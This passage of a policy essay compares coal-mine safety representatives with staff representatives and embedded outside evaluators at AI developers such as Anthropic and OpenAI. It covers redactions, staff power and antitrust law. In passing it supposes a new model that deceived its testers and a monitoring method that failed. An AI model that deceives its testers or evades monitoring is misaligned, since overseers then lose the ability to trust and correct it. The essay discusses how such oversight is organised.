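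Staff can also notice when safety work is under pressure, even if the pressure never appears in a test report. They know if managers have cut the testing time from four weeks to one, or asked someone to reword a worrying finding. Outside evaluators value this knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

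The record of staff pressure is mixed. Lovely recalls in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse in 2019 after widespread employee opposition. Palantir took over the work. In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against letting the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Both companies still agreed to deals allowing "any lawful use" in classified work.

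Managers' promises haven't always lasted either. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Lovely says the board met only once, in 2015. Managers would find it harder to ignore a representative with a legal right to call meetings and get answers.

These examples support the claim that AI staff have useful knowledge and some bargaining power, but they don't show that electing a representative would make models safer. The best estimates of safety benefits come from union coal mines and apply to AI only by analogy. Researchers have counted broken bones and deaths in mines, but nobody has a comparable count of disasters that an AI developer's staff might have prevented.

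A trial could at least test the earlier steps. A developer could introduce representatives in some product teams before others, then compare the two groups on how many test failures reached senior managers, how quickly the teams fixed them and how often outside evaluators found problems that staff already knew about. Teams with representatives might report more failures at first, just as safer mines can report more minor injuries.

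### Shares and who bears the risk

AI staff often own shares in the company, so a delayed release could cost them a lot of money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess, a standard an elected employee would normally fail to meet.

Miners also depend on their mine making money, and some of them still close it. Brookings argues that AI staff have less reason than executives to maximise the share price whatever the consequences. That may be true, but their reason could still be strong. A company could fix the value of a representative's shares during their term, so that delaying a release wouldn't make them poorer. They would still have to face colleagues whose shares had fallen.

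A more serious difference is who is at risk. Mine representatives get part of their authority from speaking for the people in danger. AI representatives mostly couldn't claim that authority, because a released model usually endangers their colleagues no more than anyone else.

Elected safety representatives at an AI developer could claim to know things that managers might prefer to ignore. That is a good reason to give them access to evidence and a right to have an outsider examine their objections. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should accept. Someone who answers to the public is better placed to decide that.

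### When most of the staff want to go ahead

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned, and he was back within days. Brookings cites this as an example of how powerful AI staff are, and it is a good one. But the staff used their power to overturn a decision by the board, which was supposed to oversee the chief executive.

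The letter doesn't prove that the staff who signed it cared little about safety. The board had explained very little, and they may have feared that the company would collapse, in which many had a financial stake. But an elected representative who asked colleagues what to do that week would have received clear instructions to oppose the board. Whether or not a majority of staff are right about a danger, other concerns can also influence their position.

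Mining law partly deals with this by letting a representative stop a job without a vote, though a majority of the workers can remove the representative afterwards. Staff at an AI developer might remove one because a delayed release had postponed when they could sell their shares.

A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would make this less likely, but it would also make a bad representative harder to remove. Giving the people who test models their own representative would also help, because the rest of the company couldn't outvote them.

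### Secrets and disagreements between experts

A miner can tell the whole crew that methane has reached 2%, but a safety representative at an AI developer might be forbidden to tell colleagues on other projects that a new model had deceived its testers. Voters would then struggle to judge whether the representative was doing a good job, and the representative couldn't easily ask them for expert advice.

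A company may want to withhold much of the evidence an outside reviewer sees. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain how far they depended on the redacted evidence.

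Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the full details would help other developers speed up, which could be both true and convenient for Anthropic. A staff representative could copy part of METR's arrangement by telling voters how many objections managers had rejected and whether managers had allowed the reasons to be shared.

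Even people who see the evidence may disagree about what it means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Queensland miners can measure methane against a 2.5% limit, while judging whether a model has crossed an AI threshold may depend on interviews that careful people interpret differently.

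This makes it unwise to give one representative the final word. It is a weaker argument against a notice that triggers a quick review, because the representative needs only a reasonable concern and the reviewer decides whether the concern is justified. Mine representatives also make judgements that experts dispute, such as whether an emergency team has enough trained members.

### If AI replaces the researchers

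Lovely observes that AI researchers are working to make themselves obsolete and would lose their bargaining power before everyone else did, though they still have it for now. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own, although ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

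Legal powers would last longer than bargaining power. A safety representative at a Queensland mine can stop dangerous work even if the mine could quickly replace every miner. AI staff who want similar rights would do better to ask while their employers still need them.

But automation could also take away the knowledge that makes representatives useful. If AI agents run most of the tests and summarise the results, fewer people will notice when something looks wrong. A representative would then need the right to examine the agents' work directly, and enough time and computing power to do it. Eventually, an outside evaluator with good tools might see more than the staff do.

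### Embedded evaluators and industry representatives

Like the industry representatives in Australian coal mines, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 do not depend on the site's managers for a salary or promotion. This similarity is useful, but the two roles otherwise differ a great deal.

| | Industry representative in Queensland | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
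|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The miners' union, after a ballot of its members | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| What they can see | Any part of any coal mine, and its safety documents | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | A handful of models, selected tests and records, and anything else OpenAI agrees to |
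| What limits their reports | They can use information only for safety purposes | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Power to stop work | Yes | None in the published terms | None in the published terms |

Miners can call an industry representative for help, and union members can vote for somebody else at the next election. AI staff can't call on an evaluator for help or vote for a different one. The company chooses the evaluator, who reports to the company and the public. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says some experts worry about evaluators' independence for this reason. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants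 six METR researchers employee-level access*. But those inspectors work for the regulator, and the bank doesn't choose them.

An outsider who visits several companies can also spot recurring failures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot during those months that did something like this, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Queensland's industry representatives do the same for gas and dust problems in mines, but they can also enter mines without an invitation.

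Staff representatives and evaluators could help each other. An evaluator may have the time and expertise to test a suspicion, while a representative knows which team to ask. The arrangement works only if they can talk freely. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of its evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A miner would hesitate to report a bad roof to an industry representative who had to tell the manager first. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another term, under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.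 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

### Whether the companies have kept their promise

By 15 October, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, METR. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what the company removed. Talks had been difficult, and Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

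Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing commercial ties of this kind. The promise didn't cover METR's heavily redacted November report, because that work had begun well before the promise was made.

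OpenAI hasn't yet given independent evaluators the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, without payment from the company. They can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce can therefore bypass OpenAI's managers, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

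The evaluators' independence also varies. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire turned it down. He welcomes the pilot overall but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It has agreed to aim for a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

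### Agreements between staff of rival developers

The Astral Codex Ten post proposes strike agreements between staff at rival companies, which are attractive partly for legal reasons. Competing companies that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, but according to the post, agreements between unions get less scrutiny.

Good intentions don't necessarily protect companies from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that an engineering society couldn't defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that the ban protected public safety.

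American antitrust law gives workers an exemption. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court said it applied when a union acted in its own interest and didn't combine with groups outside the labour movement. An agreement between AI staff could fail on either point. If they were striking only to protect the public, a court might not accept that they were acting in their own interest as workers. And if managers at OpenAI had quietly encouraged their staff to make the agreement, it would look more like one between companies.

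Involving managers could expose a staff group to antitrust claims. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), small mining companies accused the union of agreeing with large ones to impose higher wages across the industry and drive the small ones out of business. The Supreme Court held that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage scale on others. A staff group that promised OpenAI's managers that it would restrain Anthropic could face a similar accusation.

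According to the Astral Codex Ten post, an agreement would also carry more legal risk if it looked like a private understanding between the two chief executives. The author would welcome some borderline cases anyway, partly because a court might take longer to decide them than companies take to build human-level AI. That delay would do little to help an employee who is sued in the meantime. The post adds that a legally recognised union would have broader exemptions but would face closer scrutiny if it went beyond working conditions.

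Sharing warnings would be safer than agreeing to strike. Mine representatives from competing companies meet at union conferences and compare hazards. Safety representatives at AI companies could tell each other that a common monitoring method had failed, without discussing release dates or promising to stop work. Their employers might still object that the warning revealed a secret. If so, an evaluator that worked with both companies could pass on the warning without saying where the failure had happened, provided its contracts allowed it.
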